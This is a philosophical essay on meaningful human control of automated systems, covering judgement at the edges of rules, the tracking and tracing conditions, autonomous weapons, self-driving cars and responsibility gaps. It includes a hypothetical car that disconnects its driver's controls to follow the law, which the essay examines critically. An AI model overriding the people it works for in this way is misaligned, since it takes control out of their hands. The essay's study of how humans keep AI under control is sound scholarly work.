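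This objection is right about easy cases, which is why the fifth step includes the word "sometimes". A radiographer who runs the tool on a standing 50-year-old has made an easy decision, and it would be odd to praise her judgement. But Wittgenstein thought that even in such cases people know how to apply a written rule because of training and shared practice, not because of the rule itself, so a limit that staff apply without thinking still depends on their having learned how to apply it.

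The practice may also differ from one group to another. In Schauer's baseball example, American League and National League umpires used to work from the same rule book but called strikes differently, and no umpire was free to use the other league's standard. Each league had a clear rule, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rule book alone. Similarly, a provider's engineers might take "fixed scanner" to mean one that takes pictures of standing patients, while a hospital's radiographers take it to mean one bolted to the floor. Both groups would find the limit easy to apply, and neither would know that they disagreed.

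People also have to recognise which cases are easy. Fuller defended the lawyers' habit of inventing borderline cases partly because it helps them find where the penumbra begins. His remark about the noisy car suggests a rough test: whether the answer is the same under every plausible purpose of the limit. It is the same for the standing 50-year-old, but for the 17-year-old it depends on why the provider left children out. The man with the implant would pass the test if nobody noticed the implant, so the test can't replace an attentive doctor.

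### The case for firm rules

Even someone who accepts that rules need judgement at their edges may want as little of it as possible. Schauer defended firm rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Any general rule will sometimes give a result that its purpose does not support, but if people depart from the rule whenever they think this has happened, they are deciding each case afresh rather than following a rule. Schauer thought it could be worth accepting some bad results to prevent this. People who decide afresh may make more mistakes than they would by following the rule, others can't predict what they will do, and they may be exercising a power that nobody meant to give them. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, he says that precise language can often constrain people and that this is sometimes desirable. He also cites Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, who defends strict reading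 where it leads to fewer errors, and people can investigate whether it does.

A hospital could reasonably take this advice and allow no exceptions for patients under 18 or for portable scanners, because a tired doctor with a long queue at three in the morning may persuade herself that almost anyone is near enough to an adult. The rule would do the 17-year-old little harm, since the tool only affects whose X-ray is read first, and a doctor will still read hers in the ordinary order. It would do more harm if the tool did something urgent that no person could do in time.

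The hospital could go further and have software enforce the rule, so that the tool refuses any patient whose recorded date of birth makes her younger than 18. Even then the limit would not apply itself, because someone has to choose date of birth as the thing to check, and the software acts on a record that may be wrong or, for an unconscious patient without papers, missing. Wittgenstein remarked that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. People make the same mistake if they expect the software to keep every child away from the tool.

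So firm rules don't refute the argument. Someone must still judge beforehand where to draw the line and whether strictness will do less harm than discretion, and later whether to redraw it. A firm rule also lets the hospital keep the tool away from everyone outside the limit without looking at them closely, but it cannot make the tool reliable for everyone inside. The man with the implant, for example, falls inside the limit even on the strictest reading of "adults" and "fixed scanners".

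Schauer does not defend judges who present their own choice as something the words compelled. His example is *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. A doctor who turns the 17-year-old away "because the instructions forbid it" may be doing the same if the instructions only report what the provider tested.

### From judgement to human judgement

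The five steps show that written rules eventually stop giving guidance and that a person or a machine then has to judge how to apply them, but not which of the two it should be. If the argument proved that machines cannot apply limits, it would prove the same about people, who also have to apply rules at some point without a further rule to guide them. Kant, Wittgenstein and Hart were describing how people apply rules, not comparing people with machines. A neural network doesn't use a written rule for what pneumonia looks like, so the shortcomings of written rules are no special reason to exclude it. How well machines apply vague terms is a separate question, to be answered largely by experiment.

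Anyone who wants the judge to be human therefore needs another premise. One possible premise is that whoever decides must be answerable for the decision. Hart wrote that when words do not settle a case, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". A doctor who follows clear instructions can point to them if something goes wrong. If the instructions were unclear, she has to give her own reasons, and a harmed patient can ask her for them. A machine can produce text that looks like reasons, but nobody can sue it, strike it off the medical register or expect it to feel the force of a complaint.

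Hart was explaining that judges make real choices, which doesn't show that only a human could make them. A person can also answer for a decision she left to a machine, as a hospital answers for its equipment, if she had enough control over the machine for that to be fair. Answerability therefore requires a person in control somewhere, but that person need not decide each case.

Another premise is about who has the authority to decide a rule's purpose. Aristotle told people to ask what the lawmaker would have said, which is close to a prediction, and a machine might turn out to be good at it. But Fuller thought that when people discuss a rule with others who face the same problems, and imagine the situations that might arise, they may find better means to their end and also see the end itself more clearly. Suppose that using the tool on bedside pictures would catch more cases of pneumonia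 early but push patients with collapsed lungs further down the queue. The hospital may never have decided which matters more, so whoever settles the question cannot simply look up the policy and is partly making it.

The premise is that such choices belong to the people who have to live with them, or to those they have authorised, even if a machine could guess what they would choose. Better machines would not weaken this premise, since it doesn't depend on what machines are unable to do. But it also excludes some people. A junior doctor on the night shift, for example, may have no more right than the software to change the hospital's priorities. The premise alone doesn't rule out people with the authority delegating small choices to a machine and reviewing the results.

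The remaining candidate is a person's claim to be judged as an individual. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses the term "individual justice" for the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), describes the underlying idea that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals. Consistency, by contrast, requires treating like cases alike. An employer who rejects every applicant below a certain test score is consistent, but an applicant who took the test with a fever may feel that nobody has considered her case.

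A trained system gets its behaviour by generalising from earlier cases, but people generalise too. The doctor who worries about the implant does so because she has seen metal objects obscure other patients' lungs. Generalising seems to make a trained system poorly suited to giving individual justice, but if individual justice forbids all generalising, people probably can't provide it either.

A weaker version would ask only that the decision-maker stay open to features not listed in advance, and to what the person concerned says about them. People can do this if they have time, but whether machines could do it as well is again a question about machines' abilities. Binns's conclusion is safer if the claim is to have another human being consider one's case, regardless of the effect on accuracy. That claim is plausible for a job applicant or a defendant, but a patient with suspected pneumonia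 probably cares more about getting the most accurate reading.

Binns acknowledges two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, yet two 17-year-olds of the same build may get different treatment from different doctors. Organisations may also apply human judgement unevenly, giving some people individual attention and others only the machine's output. People who set up the X-ray tool carefully and review its results might satisfy the demands for answerability and for authority over purposes without seeing every patient. But meeting a claim to individual judgement takes a person for each case, and a hospital that uses software to sort its queue is probably short of staff already.

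## How can a person control a machine that acts on its own?

It is fair to hold a hospital responsible for a decision it left to a machine only if its staff had enough control over the machine. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to specify how much is enough. They began with the older question of what sort of control people must have over their own actions to be responsible for them. They then extended the answer to actions that people carry out through machines.

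One account of meaningful human control sets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The second, tracing, is that someone who understands the system answers for it. Neither requires a person to approve everything the machine does.

### Control over one's own actions

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that are fully explained by earlier causes, such as genes and upbringing. Incompatibilists think they can't. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, believe people have a special power to escape such causes and are therefore responsible. Free will sceptics deny that anyone has this power and conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists believe a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it, as long as she controlled it in the right way.

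Hobbes, Hume and other early compatibilists thought a person was responsible for an action if it came from her own desires or character and not from outside force. But people with serious mental disorders also act on their own desires, yet are often not responsible. Compatibilists today therefore ask whether the person could control her action rationally.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this modern version mainly because it suits their problem. If responsibility came from a special human power, handing a decision to a machine might seem to remove responsibility for it automatically. Sceptics would hold nobody responsible for any weapon, however carefully people controlled it. The early version seems too easy to satisfy, since even the soldier who fires whenever a lamp comes on meets it. She wants to press the button, and nobody forces her to.

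Choosing a theory because it is useful doesn't show it is true, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider debate about free will. But a libertarian about free will could probably accept much of their account. She could say that a commander freely chose to launch a weapon and is responsible for that choice, whatever causes operate inside the weapon afterwards.

### Guidance control

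The theory they used comes from *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produced it is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is whatever process led to the action, such as weighing up its drawbacks.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of that book, Fischer and Ravizza describe weak responsiveness as only a first approximation. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain what moderate responsiveness adds. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a good reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. This pattern makes no sense, and it would be odd to treat her as responsible for the purchase. Fischer and Ravizza therefore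 require the good reasons a person would recognise for acting differently to form an understandable pattern and to include some moral ones.

The person must also be able to act on the reasons she recognises. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go outside and help someone in the street, yet be unable to do it. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of this ability than of the ability to recognise reasons. They require only one possible case in which the same mechanism operates and the person acts differently because she recognises a good reason to. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any of them.

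Many philosophers have criticised that last claim, and it is plainly false for machines. A self-driving car may brake for a lorry and fail to brake for a cyclist, even if its sensors detect both. A machine therefore needs a stricter test than one successful reaction.

Guidance control doesn't require the person to have had a real alternative, unlike what Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, calls "regulative control". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the musician Frank Zappa playing the banjo because he wants to. He doesn't know that a demon would have made him play if he had shown any sign of stopping. Zappa could not have done otherwise, but he seems to be playing freely because the demon never had to act. To check, we imagine the demon is gone and ask what the mechanism that led Zappa to play would do if Jimi Hendrix asked him to pick up a guitar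 instead. If Zappa would put down the banjo, his playing was responsive to reasons.

This is useful for thinking about machines because people often can't intervene once a machine is running. For example, a commander can't call back a shell after firing it. But we can still ask whether the process that sent it to its target would have produced a different result if there had been a good reason for one.

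The mechanism must also be the person's own. This excludes cases such as brainwashing, where a man may respond sensibly to reasons that are someone else's. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects, and she has good evidence for both beliefs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't blame the coin for the result, because she knew it would be random.

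The usual objection to the theory also involves manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes a series of cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In the first, scientists control a murderer's decisions by stimulating his brain, though he still responds to reasons. In the second, they programmed him long before the murder. In the third, people indoctrinated him as a child, and in the last he had a normal upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the one before it, so he concludes that the last man isn't responsible either. Compatibilists have to find a difference or accept that some manipulated people are responsible. But if Pereboom is right and earlier causes do determine everything, nobody is responsible for anything, whether or not a machine is involved, so his argument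 gives no special reason to worry about AI.

### Tracking the facts

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly interested in what happens inside one person's mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. They cite philosophers who think that a person's mind extends into the objects she uses, though their argument doesn't seem to need such a bold claim. Someone who adds up a bill on a calculator is responsible for the total she sends, whether or not the calculator is part of her mind.

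The question is then whether the whole process, including the machine, responds to reasons. To make this more exact, they borrowed the idea of tracking from a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. Nozick was trying to explain why a true belief backed by good evidence may still not be knowledge.

In their example, a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and Federer is close to winning. While she is in the kitchen making coffee, it starts to rain, play stops, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he is the new champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Her belief is true and she had good evidence for it, but she didn't know that he had won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had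 lost.

Nozick therefore added two conditions about what would happen if things were different. If the belief were false, the person would not hold it, and if it were true, she would. Suppose that an army uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. Applied to this system, the two conditions are:

1. If no children were present, the system would not report any.
2. If children were present, the system would report them.

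A system that always reports "no children" is right whenever a street is empty, so it meets the first condition but fails the second, while a system that always reports children fails the first. The conditions also exclude a system that is right by luck. If a drone's camera has frozen on a picture of an empty street and the street is still empty, the report is correct, but it would have been the same if the street had just filled with children leaving school.

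Ordinary tests may not reveal this. If testers only ever flew the drone over empty streets, a frozen camera would get a perfect score.

### Tracking human reasons

A system could detect children perfectly and still be out of control, for example if it fired at the target anyway. Another could have firm instructions to spare children but no way to detect them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a system to track both the facts that matter and the moral reasons of the people who use it.

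They then suppose that the people at the target are not children after all, but young men carrying explosives. The men might be a lawful target, so the people in charge may have reason to change the plan, and the system's behaviour should change with it. The system should also register any further change in the facts, and adapt if that changes what people have reason to do.

They conclude that a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery lies between the people and the outcome. Being efficient, or even achieving something worthwhile, is not enough. They compare a system that does so without responding to those reasons to a person acting under the influence of a strong drug, whose behaviour has human causes but is not under anyone's rational control. Because the response must be demonstrable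 and verifiable, a system that happened to respond correctly would not qualify if nobody could show that it did.

Suppose the X-ray tool that sorts a hospital's queue detects pneumonia without error, and the hospital then decides that patients with collapsed lungs should come first. If nobody can reorder the queue to match, the tool no longer tracks the hospital's reasons, even though it still tracks the facts about pneumonia.

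The tool doesn't have to understand those reasons, just as a column of mercury tracks the temperature of a room without understanding heat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that their condition is demanding, but less demanding than accounts that require a machine to have a general capacity for moral understanding.

### The classifier that looked for snow

A system can give good results while tracking the wrong thing. One classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

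In the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could tell that it was bad. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

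The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow. Ten of the 27 said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using.

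The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from a method called LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, greys out different combinations of them and runs the classifier on each altered picture. It then fits a simple formula that weights each patch by how much it pushes the answer towards "wolf" or "husky", and highlights the patches with the most weight. After seeing that the highlighted patches were snow, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the background.

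This small experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they saw the pictures twice. It also didn't test whether such explanations would make people wrongly distrust a good classifier. But it suggests that even people with some training can look at a system's mistakes and miss what it is relying on.

LIME tests something close to Nozick's conditions, since it checks what the classifier's output would have been if part of the picture had been different. But a photograph with grey patches isn't a real scene, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't reveal some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labelled every brownish photograph "retro", no single patch would explain the label.

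The flaw in the wolf experiment was deliberate, but Ribeiro and colleagues also give an example of one that arose by accident. They trained a program to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. But it relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. They add that many researchers had trained programs on the same messages and unwittingly published them with the same weakness.

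Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that to track wolves, the classifier would have to identify wolves, but not huskies, as wolves "in a great variety of possible worlds", with green plants in the background as well as snow. They don't say how great the variety must be, but it can't include everything imaginable, since no classifier would recognise a wolf in complete darkness. Whoever tests the classifier therefore has to set its limits by deciding which backgrounds and conditions it should handle.

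### Tracing an outcome to a person

Tracking could hold even if nobody understood the system or accepted responsibility for it. The tracing condition rules out such cases. It draws on the ordinary practice of blaming people for what they did earlier. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, that person is responsible instead.

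Unlike drink-driving, where the same person drinks and drives, an AI system involves many people, who build, check and use it. To explain what this changes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an aeroplane's collision-avoidance system, which makes the plane swerve away from another that is dangerously near. They say pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency, when they have only fractions of a second to react. But a pilot can override it, and has good reason to if the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden that plane's system.

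Van den Hoven had argued in 1998 that the pilot's responsibility begins before he takes off. He should check, or have somebody check, whether the equipment will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have done this but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the collision even though he could do nothing at the time. His responsibility would come from his earlier failure to check, as the driver's comes from the decision to drink.

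The pilot can't check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, who have a duty to enable him to fulfil his own. If they failed in that duty and he had no fair chance to find out, responsibility may pass to them, or to designers who didn't properly understand what they had made. Designers also have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or needlessly difficult.

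A doctor who starts a night shift with the X-ray tool has a similar duty. She should find out whether she can move a patient up the queue herself, and whether the tool gives any warning about bedside pictures. If the provider has hidden that it never tested such pictures, her check will fail through no fault of her own. But even an honest provider and a careful doctor would probably not have thought of the man whose new implant covers part of his lung. The duty to check can reasonably cover only what a person could be expected to look for, so some limits can be noticed only when the patient arrives.

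The full tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly react to her because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must meet both requirements.

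They explain why with a case in which different people in an army hold the knowledge and the responsibility. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders agree, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Nobody means any harm, and every limit may be written down somewhere. The weapon is still out of control, because no one who knows its limits also expects to answer for what it does.

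The phrase "in a position to understand" is weaker than it may look. A commander with an unread manual on her desk is in a position to understand the weapon. If there is an accident, it may be fair to blame her, since she should have read the manual, but merely having it does nothing to prevent the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is not only for finding someone to blame, and that there should always be people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. Preventing those outcomes requires someone who has read the manual.

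### Control from a distance

The two conditions give an answer to a dispute about autonomous weapons. Some critics, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, argue that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper procedure for choosing targets, such as NATO's, before they send the weapon out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being near the event in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon she can't assess.

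Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can obey the law in the place where it would be used, whether the enemy could take it over, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and how well its operators know it. A general who has to consider all this in the middle of a campaign might approve the drone's use without knowing the answers.

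Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that a robot deciding by itself to attack in an unpredictable setting would not be under meaningful human control, partly because it could not tell ordinary civilians from those who seemed to have joined the fighting. Their conclusion was about the machines of the time, and they left open that later weapons might meet both conditions in suitable operations. People can also make tracking easier by changing the setting. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road without them.

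### Where judgement comes in

Taken literally, Nozick's conditions allow no mistakes, so no machine-learning system would meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on what the system is used for. Suppose a detector notices 99 of every 100 groups of children its camera passes. A town could reasonably use it to decide which streets need a school crossing. If an army used it to check 1,000 targets with children nearby, it would miss the children at about ten of them. The error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the detector is reliable enough.

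A system that does well on average can still have a particular weakness, and Todd and Tognazzini raise a similar problem for guidance control. They imagine a man called Tony who recognises that slapping people hurts them and that this is a reason not to do it, except in the case of one person, whom he slaps to amuse his friends. Tony's mechanism responds to reasons in almost all cases, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require perfection. They wrote that how much regularity to require is "a matter of judgment". Their theory therefore seems to make Tony responsible, although he could not have recognised the reason that mattered. As one repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present in the case.

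A hospital's control over an X-ray tool raises the same difficulty, even though nobody would blame the tool. The tool may detect pneumonia in nearly every patient who has it but always miss it behind a certain implant. If one such weakness meant that the tool wasn't tracking, no useful tool would count as tracking. But if only average performance mattered, the hospital would count as in control even for patients on whom the tool always fails. Somebody has to decide which weaknesses the hospital can tolerate and which put a group of patients outside the tool's limits.

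The tracking condition also doesn't specify which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must decide this case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. A self-driving car should follow all the written rules of the road and some of the unwritten ones, such as letting another driver merge, but perhaps not its owner's own interpretation of the rules. It doesn't need to respond to the laws of war. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot should. Two people could accept the tracking condition and agree about everything a car does, yet disagree about whether it is under control because they disagree about which customs it should follow.

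The relevant reasons can also be bad ones. Suppose a commander wants a military advantage and knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to get it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that both conditions for control hold in this case, since the weapon behaves in line with her reasons and she is plainly guilty. Control makes it possible to hold her responsible, but it doesn't make her behave well. People can also disagree about whose reasons should count.

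It also takes judgement to decide who understands a system well enough. One example is a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The old crew knows this, so when the gauge shows 11 tonnes, they know they have 10. A new crew that hasn't been told will think they have 11. The gauge tracks the fuel for the old crew but not for the new one, although the gauge itself hasn't changed. Telling the new crew about the error at the handover could therefore determine whether they have control.

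Few AI systems have faults as easy to correct as the gauge's. A doctor can't correct the X-ray tool's answers on bedside pictures by subtracting a tenth, so she may know every limit in the provider's instructions and still not understand the tool well enough to use it for the patient in front of her.

Even so, the account doesn't necessarily require a person to decide whether each new case falls within the limits. If a hospital had good reason to exclude bedside pictures, a tool that reliably rejected them for that reason would be tracking it without a doctor's help. But someone would still have to know how reliably the tool rejected them, and take responsibility for any it let through.

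## Whose reasons count, and is responding to them enough?

A self-driving car that brakes whenever its driver touches the pedal responds to the driver's reasons, but it may ignore those of a nearby cyclist or of a town that wants safe roads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left it to people to decide case by case which reasons a system should track. Other philosophers have tried to make that choice more systematic, and some doubt that tracking the right reasons amounts to human control.

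These disputes affect who has to judge a system's limits, and when. Some accounts require a person who can judge them while the system is running. Others require that judgement only beforehand, and a few don't require it at all.

### Near and distant reasons

A driver may steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, is on her way home, wants an early night and hopes to do well at work the next day. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, discusses a scale on which Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons from near to distant. Near reasons, such as the intention to brake, are usually simple and come just before the action. Distant reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more complex and explain many near ones. Traffic laws and social norms are more distant still and mostly express the reasons of governments and the public.

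Only the order of the reasons matters, not the time between them and the action. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a near reason, even if her command takes 14 minutes to arrive.

The scale helps to explain what went wrong in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla replied that the driver should have been watching, and that the car had warned him several times to take the wheel. If only near reasons counted, the car was under his control, because it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that intention. Its sensors didn't recognise the lorry, and it didn't detect that a driver who ignored its warnings was in no position to help. A better system could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. More automation can therefore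 give people more control, if it makes the car respond better to what they want.

Near and distant reasons can also conflict. Suppose a car acts on the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. Lucy, who distrusts automation, is driving herself home in thick fog. She doesn't see a wreck in her lane and means to drive straight on. Driving straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car steers around the wreck.

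John then arrives with his car on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. His intention to drive on fits his plan to go home, but both conflict with a more distant reason, the legal duty to help at accidents. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and calls the emergency services.

Most people would probably want Lucy's car. John's is harder to accept, even though he has a poor excuse. Suppose he were instead taking a child with a severe allergic reaction to hospital. A police officer would probably let him drive on, but the car would still stop, because his reason is nearer than the law. Its designers could add an exception for medical emergencies, but they couldn't list every good reason for not stopping. They could also let drivers overrule the law, but then John could drive on when he was merely tired, as well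 as when he had a sick child in the car.

The same problem would arise in a hospital that uses an X-ray tool to sort its queue. A doctor who notices an unfamiliar implant and wants to move the patient up has a near reason, while the hospital's policy of following the tool's order is a more distant one. If the software always favoured the policy, it would ignore the person best placed to see that the tool had reached its limits. The scale helps designers list the reasons a system might follow, but they still have to judge beforehand which should take priority, and a design like John's car leaves the user no way to act on her own judgement later. Research on such designs continues in Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

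### Good reasons and mistaken ones

Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also know a fact without seeing that it counts in favour of an action. Both kinds of reason occur at every distance on the scale, since someone can be wrong about her career or about the next turning.

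He argues that systems should track normative reasons. A person with an irresistible craving for a drug has motivating reasons to take it, because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. She lacks control because she can't act on her good reasons to stop. The tracking condition gets much of its plausibility from theories that explain control this way, so it should be about good reasons too.

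This choice could determine whom a weapon kills. If a commander mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, a weapon that tracks her motivating reasons will attack it, but one that tracks her normative reasons won't. The choice also matters when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought such a weapon was under control because it behaved in line with the commander's reasons. If it has to track normative reasons, it fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to strong reasons not to fire. The commander is still guilty, so something other than tracking has to explain why.

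Veluwenkamp thinks the tracing condition can do this, and he gives another argument for relying on it. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. For a utilitarian, a man should visit his mother if the visit would produce the most happiness, not because she is his mother. If all reasons are like this, a car's operator and its designer have the same reasons, and knowing that the car tracks them doesn't tell us which of the two is responsible for a crash.

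He sees three possible responses. Defenders of tracking could reject such moral theories, but many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and use tracking only to specify how the system should behave. He prefers this last option. It seems sensible even for people who reject utilitarianism, since the driver, the manufacturer and the town all have a reason for the car to avoid a cyclist, and a car that avoids her could be tracking any of their reasons.

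His version makes the designers' work harder, though, because they can ask drivers what they intend but have to judge for themselves what drivers have good reason to do. Someone must also understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, but that person could judge the system's limits before anyone uses it.

It also seems odd to call this control. A machine that always did what people ought to want, whatever they actually wanted, would track their normative reasons perfectly, but it would seem more like a wise ruler than a machine under anyone's control.

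### Tracking with nobody there

A machine that weighed moral reasons as a thoughtful person does could satisfy the tracking condition with no human involved in a particular decision. This is awkward for an account of human control, because only the machine's style of deciding would be human, in the way that chess commentators call some moves human and others typical of a computer.

Defenders of the account could reply that it also requires tracing. If nobody understood the machine and accepted responsibility for it, it would not be under meaningful human control, however well it behaved. They could also reply that no machine can respond to people's reasons, because machines don't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. This reply is weaker, because responding, in this account, requires only that a system's behaviour change as people's reasons change, and a machine might do that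 without valuing anything.

However, the person who satisfies the tracing condition may be a designer who finished her work months earlier, so the objection is right about particular decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, since they think people can be in control from a distance. Whether this is a flaw depends on why someone wanted a human involved. A passenger who only wants the car to brake in time has no reason to complain. But a rejected job applicant who wanted another person to consider her case gains nothing from a designer who thought carefully about applicants in general.

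### Supervisors, commanders and groups of drivers

Some philosophers start with the person's role rather than with how the system responds. According to Veluwenkamp, Sven Nyholm thinks of people as supervisors of autonomous systems and uses philosophical work on collaboration to explain what people and systems do together. Someone who supervises a new employee needs to know which tasks he can handle and when to check on him. If supervising a machine is similar, the supervisor has to judge the machine's limits during use, at least while she can still step in.

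Johannes Himmelreich instead emphasises the control that people have by giving orders. An officer who orders soldiers to take a hill doesn't decide where each of them aims, but she can be responsible for the attack because it happens on her order. If the same is true of autonomous weapons, a commander must judge a weapon's limits before she gives the order, and may not be able to afterwards.

Sparrow would reply that the commander is answering for choices she didn't make. Officers already answer for their soldiers' choices to some extent, but soldiers can refuse an unlawful order and answer for their own actions. A weapon can do neither, so its commander has to foresee more than the commander of a platoon does.

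Veluwenkamp also mentions a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to hold the drivers of self-driving cars responsible as a group, which could justify a tax or compulsory insurance. Insurance would pay the victims of a crash without anyone having to judge a particular car's limits, but it would do little to prevent the crash.

### Is there a responsibility gap at all?

People who want to close responsibility gaps assume that such gaps exist. Veluwenkamp lists Daniel Tigard among those who deny that technology creates them, and Peter Königs among those who discuss whether they would be a problem in themselves. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a shortage.

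Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed. They then argue as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
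3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

This argument is only as strong as its definition of a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. Such a mismatch involves no contradiction, because theories and intuitions often disagree. Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons also still holds if nobody can answer for the deaths they cause, whether or not blame is "fitting".

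Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see responsibility gaps too readily. Sometimes a harm is an accident and nobody deserves blame. Other times, people overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. Suppose a factory machine injures a worker because the safety officers never put a crucial precaution in place. The staff who run the machine have an excuse, since the precaution was not their job, but the safety officers don't. Similarly, nobody may be driving a self-driving car when it crashes, but its engineers may have been negligent.

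Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to comparing machines with adults. Sparrow said that if a human had bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons, we would charge him with a war crime. Himmelreich makes a similar comparison when he defines a responsibility gap as requiring that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think young children are a better comparison, because they too can't respond properly to moral reasons, and we don't think something is missing when we can't blame them. But when a small child hurts somebody, people usually ask who was supposed to be watching. The comparison therefore moves the question of responsibility to the adults, but it doesn't show that one of them is always responsible.

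### From blame to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the idea of responsibility gaps with that of control gaps. They define "moral control" as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but people can build it to imitate the ability. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate.

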